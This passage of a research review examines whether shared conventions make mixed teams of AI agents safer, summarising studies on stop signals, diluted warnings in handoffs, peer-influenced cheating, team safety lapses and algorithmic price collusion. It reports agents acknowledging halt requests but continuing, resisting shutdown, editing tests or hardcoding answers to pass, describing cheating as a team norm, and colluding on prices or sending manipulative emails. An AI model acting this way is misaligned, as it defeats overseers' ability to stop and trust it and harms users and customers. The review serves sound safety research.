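Most of this evidence concerns preference tuning in general, not training to refuse harmful requests. The Mistral experiment used UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The only safety-related data identified was in the Archangel test from the study of common-ground acts. Its models were trained on a mixture of three datasets, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which is meant to make assistants both helpful and harmless. Because the researchers tested only the full mixture, their results don't show whether the safety examples caused the 39% fall in agreement after PPO.

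Shapira and colleagues compared released models, many of which may have been trained on safety examples. But their comparison measures the combined effect of all the changes made between the base model and the released one. The studies by Shenfeld and colleagues and by Sullivan and Koller used tasks such as math, with no safety data.

To isolate the effect of safety examples, researchers would have to tune two copies of one base model on the same general preferences and add those examples to only one. They could then pair each model with people, copies of itself and models from other developers, and count how often it asks for clarification when a request could be harmful or innocent. A model that has learned to refuse whenever it is unsure might ask less often than people do, while one whose safety examples include asking first might ask more often.

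## Do shared conventions make groups of different models safer?

Developers mostly train and test a model's safety in conversations with one user. Once deployed, the model may take instructions from another developer's model or hand work to it. Safe behavior then depends on how both models treat certain signals:

- If one model refuses a task, its partner has to treat this as a decision, not as a fault to get around by rewording the request or asking another agent.
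- If one model finds a danger, every agent that later handles the work has to pass the warning on.
- Before a step that nobody can undo, a model has to ask, and its partner has to understand that silence does not mean yes.
- If someone with authority stops the work, every agent has to stop.

### A warning in English and a warning in code

Suppose agent A reviews documents, and agent B, which comes from another developer, sends them to customers. A finds a summary that contains confidential details and lacks the security team's approval. It writes to B, "Do not send this until the security team approves it."

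Before reading the message, B thinks there is a 5% chance that sending the summary is forbidden. From human text, it has learned that people write such messages in 90% of cases where sending is forbidden and 1% of cases where it is allowed. By Bayes' rule, the chance is now

0.05 · 0.90 / (0.05 · 0.90 + 0.95 · 0.01) = 83%.

B can now ask the security team for approval, although it never met A in training.

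Suppose instead that A's developer trained it to mark such documents "H2". Copies of A always hold back a document with this mark, so the code works perfectly in tests among them. But to B, "H2" could be a version number. If B considers the mark equally likely to appear on any document, the chance stays at 5%, and B sends the summary. A safety signal can therefore become a private convention, just as a Hanabi hint can.

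Understanding the warning prevents a leak only if B also has enough to lose by leaking. Suppose B gains *g* by sending an allowed document and loses *c* by sending a forbidden one. After the English warning, holding the document is better for B if *c* is more than about 0.21*g*. After the code, *c* would have to exceed 19*g*. A fairly small concern for security is therefore enough when the warning is in plain English. But if B's training rewarded finished tasks and ignored leaks, *c* is zero, and B sends the document however well it understands the warning.

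Pretraining might also supply some of this concern. People in pretraining text often heed warnings, and a model that imitates them may heed warnings too. But fine-tuning can outweigh this habit, and developers fine-tune their models differently.

### Understanding a stop request without obeying it

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested whether models obey a new signal that a server can send to an AI agent. The signal is a standard line, such as one containing the word "deny" or "halt", with an explanation in English.

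When given the signal to withdraw at login, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always withdrew. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash withdrew in 55% to 75% of the runs in which they received it, while Llama 3.3 70B mostly did not engage with it. English was therefore enough for a new signal to work with some models from different developers.

Stopping agents that had already started work was harder. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were checking a server's health when the signal to halt appeared. None of 20 agents mentioned it when it was in the output of a command. When it was a message in the conversation, all 20 acknowledged it, but none stopped. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time in the same set-up, so the models gave the same request different weight. A failure to understand English can't explain why the GPT models kept working. When the signal contained only a warning, none of 100 agents passed it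 on to their operator. These are older models, and the health check was harmless, so the results may not hold for current models or more dangerous tasks.

An agent may also have good reason to ignore a stop request. *ShutdownMod* (2026) points out that if an agent can't verify who sent a request, its response may reflect this uncertainty as well as its willingness to stop. An agent that obeyed every "stop" in the documents it read would be easy to sabotage. Because a common language lets strangers understand a signal but also makes it easy to forge, *ShutdownMod* gives agents a way to check a signature.

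Giving a command more authority does not guarantee that models will obey it either. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, cites an experiment in which models resisted shutdown more often when the command was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. It recommends conventional measures that work regardless of what the model writes, such as revoking the model's credentials. Munirathinam tested a similar measure, a program that ended the run as soon as the halt signal appeared. The program stopped all 120 runs across six models, compared with 23% of runs when the models had to stop themselves.

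### How a warning loses its force

In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied warnings that pass through an intermediate message, or handoff. In one example, a reviewer notes that a summary for a vendor lacks security approval. The handoff mentions the approval but describes it as a formality that should not delay sending. The next agent acknowledges that approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

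The main experiment used six model configurations over 1,296 episodes. In every episode, the reviewer had correctly identified the problem. The final agent saw the handoff but not the full policy.

| Type of handoff | Warning lost its force | Agent chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Warning passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Warning absorbed into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated descriptions of the risk as low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
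| Responsibility deferred to someone else | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Several rounds of compression | 97.2% | 31.9% |

The rates in the last column partly reflect the final agent's instructions, which were to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let mere caveats block an action. To test repairs, Sun and colleagues reused 64 handoffs, most of them damaged. Restoring the instruction to stop, the missing condition, the person who could resolve it and a safe alternative cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. Telling the final agent to check for authorization, without repairing the handoffs, cut them to 1.6%.

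A shared language doesn't prevent this kind of failure. The agent that reads "a formality" understands the phrase as its author meant it, but the message itself is wrong. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) describes a similar privacy problem, in which a handoff keeps a fact but drops the rule about who may see it. It recommends separate fields for such rules.

Explicit formats can help, but they have limits. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) compared structured handoffs with signed ones, which let a program detect changes made in transit. With the small model Qwen3-8B, signing reduced unsafe actions under attack by 60.4 percentage points. Two other small models did slightly worse with signed handoffs when there was no attacker. A format, like written coordination principles, also works only if developers adopt it in advance.

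### Does safe behavior hold in mixed teams?

Few experiments put safety-trained models from different developers in one group and measure whether their behavior changes. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), for example, normally uses the same model to delegate a task and to perform it. This setup isolates the effect of delegation but doesn't test how models behave with unfamiliar partners.

The closest experiment is in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026). Agents were given coding tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the instructions. An agent could pass all five only by cheating, either by editing the tests or writing in the expected answer. Each team had three agents and a scripted teammate, which said it had cheated, said it had left the test failing and reported it, or stayed silent. In 420 teams, all three agents ran the same model.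 The table shows the percentage of agents that cheated.

| Model | Silent teammate | Honest teammate | Cheating teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.3 | 45.0 | 98.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78.3 | 73.3 | 90.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The scripted messages were the same for every model, so this part of the experiment shows how different models respond to the same unfamiliar partner. More than 90% of the Claude agents read the teammate's message, and none cheated. When the teammate had cheated, 87% to 97% of Claude agents told the user, compared with at most 20% of any other model's agents. DeepSeek agents read the same English messages and changed their behavior sharply in both directions. GPT-5.6 Sol agents never read the messages, and most had written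 in the expected answer before the teammate posted anything.

A common language can also spread a harmful convention. After hearing from a cheating teammate, 35.6% of the DeepSeek agents that cheated described cheating as normal practice, compared with 2.1% when the teammate was silent. Agents wrote about a "team norm", although usually only the scripted teammate had mentioned cheating.

The other 60 teams combined models from three developers. Their agents cheated 60.0% of the time with a silent teammate, 65.0% with an honest one and 71.7% with a cheating one. Unlike in the same-model teams, an honest teammate did not reduce cheating. But each figure comes from only 60 agents, so even the 11.7-point difference between the silent and cheating conditions has a standard error of almost 9 points. The rates also depend on which models were in each team. Ozer and colleagues treat these results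 as descriptive, and the results are too uncertain to show whether mixing developers makes teams more or less honest.

The agents also had little chance to influence one another, because they were instructed not to discuss their tasks. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) measured direct influence between seven open-weight models. Two models classified the same text, and if they disagreed, one saw the other's answer and explanation before deciding again. The influence score ran from 0 (the other model's answer had no effect) to 1 (the largest possible shift toward that answer).

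Most scores exceeded 0.5. The size of the shift depended more on the model being influenced than on the model influencing it, but the pairing also mattered. GPT-OSS-20B was influenced 17% to 79% less by other models than by a copy of itself, while Llama 3.3 70B was influenced 13% to 27% more. Consistency alone did not protect a model from influence, since Gemma 3 27B almost always repeated its own answers when working alone but was the easiest to sway. The tasks involved sentiment, common sense and sarcasm. If safety judgments shift similarly, testing a model with copies of itself won't show how it acts with other models.

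Adding models to a group doesn't ensure that a safe answer prevails. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) tested agents that consult several subagents. When one subagent recommended a dangerous action, another gave a safer answer in 84.0% of tasks, but the safer answer decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

Understanding a partner does not make a model cooperative. *CoopEval* (2026) paired models in social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if they cooperate. All the modern models defected throughout the unmodified games, usually giving self-interest as at least part of the reason. Mechanisms designed to sustain cooperation varied greatly in how well they worked in groups of different models. The study measured how models respond to incentives, not whether they share signals.

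### Copies of one model can be less safe together

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that teams made up of one model are often less safe than that model alone, which suggests that shared conventions are not enough to make a team safe. They asked either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight programmers to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but it could not do both.

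The teams usually caught fewer cases than the single agent. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. Transcripts showed that agents in teams were less likely to check the whole program for safety problems. When they found a problem, they were more likely to ignore it or treat it as somebody else's responsibility.

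Giving the agents a group chat did not reliably close the gap. On the sepsis task, the most reliable solution was to write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any part of the program. Before that, the agents could understand one another, but none of them was responsible for the result.

### Shared mistakes are not shared conventions

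Two models may also agree because they make the same factual error, which is different from sharing a convention. If everyone else began to use "green" to mean red, a model would have reason to switch too. But if a model wrongly rates a drug as safe, agreement with other models doesn't help, because it doesn't change the drug's effects.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

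| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33.3% |

Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. A model from a second developer is therefore a less independent check than it seems, and may become even less independent as models improve. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the models shared signals, and models that share factual errors can still use opposite light codes in the cat-and-dog game.

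Kim and colleagues also simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some agreement between the models is legitimate, because some applicants suit the job better than others, but the result shows that using different models doesn't give applicants 20 independent chances.

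Similarity also affects models that grade other models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures similarity with a version of Cohen's kappa that adjusts chance agreement for the models' accuracy. Suppose two models each give the correct answer a probability of 0.8 on questions with four options. If their errors were independent, they would agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or 0.653. If they actually agree with probability 0.75, kappa is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.28.

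Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, and this relationship held after controlling for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

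Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Neither study tested safety decisions directly. But if a reviewing model has the same blind spot as the model it reviews, it will miss the resulting errors even if the two share a language.

### Coordination that harms outsiders

Models can also coordinate in ways that benefit them and harm others. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The agents could see past prices but could not send messages. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

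Pairs of GPT-4 agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. In a repeat of the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79. The competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist controlling both firms would have charged 1.92.

As a convention, a high price differs from driving on the right because one firm can gain by departing from it. In a four-firm example from Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), each firm earns 0.20 per round if all charge the monopoly price. If one cuts its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34 that round and the others earn 0.08 each. High prices can last if firms expect such a cut to start a price war. Fish and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-4's written plans. When they replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set higher prices.

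These experiments measure how agents coordinate while pursuing their own profits, not whether they make the same mistakes. The firms compete for customers, but all can gain from high prices. They may settle on a particular high price by tacit convention, and their customers then pay more.

The firms in the experiments by Fish and colleagues all used the same model. Lee tested whether a mixture of models would prevent collusion, using small models from four developers in 11 types of market, with 20 runs of each. When all the firms in a market used Claude, they earned 79% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. Firms in GPT-only markets earned none of it because they raised prices past the monopoly level.

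Overall, mixed markets did not differ significantly from same-model markets. Only markets with one firm from each developer were significantly less collusive than the average same-model market. Gemini started with the highest prices, and markets that included it were more collusive than same-model markets made up of their member models. Two GPT firms were enough to keep any market from settling. The effect of mixing models therefore depended on which models were in the market.

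Agents that can write to one another may also propose collusion openly. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined emails between agents running businesses. Depending on the model, between 3.5% and 38.1% of emails were misaligned, a category that included false claims, manipulation and proposals to collude. The rates are uncertain because some models sent as few as 21 emails, but every model sent at least one misaligned email in half or more of its runs.
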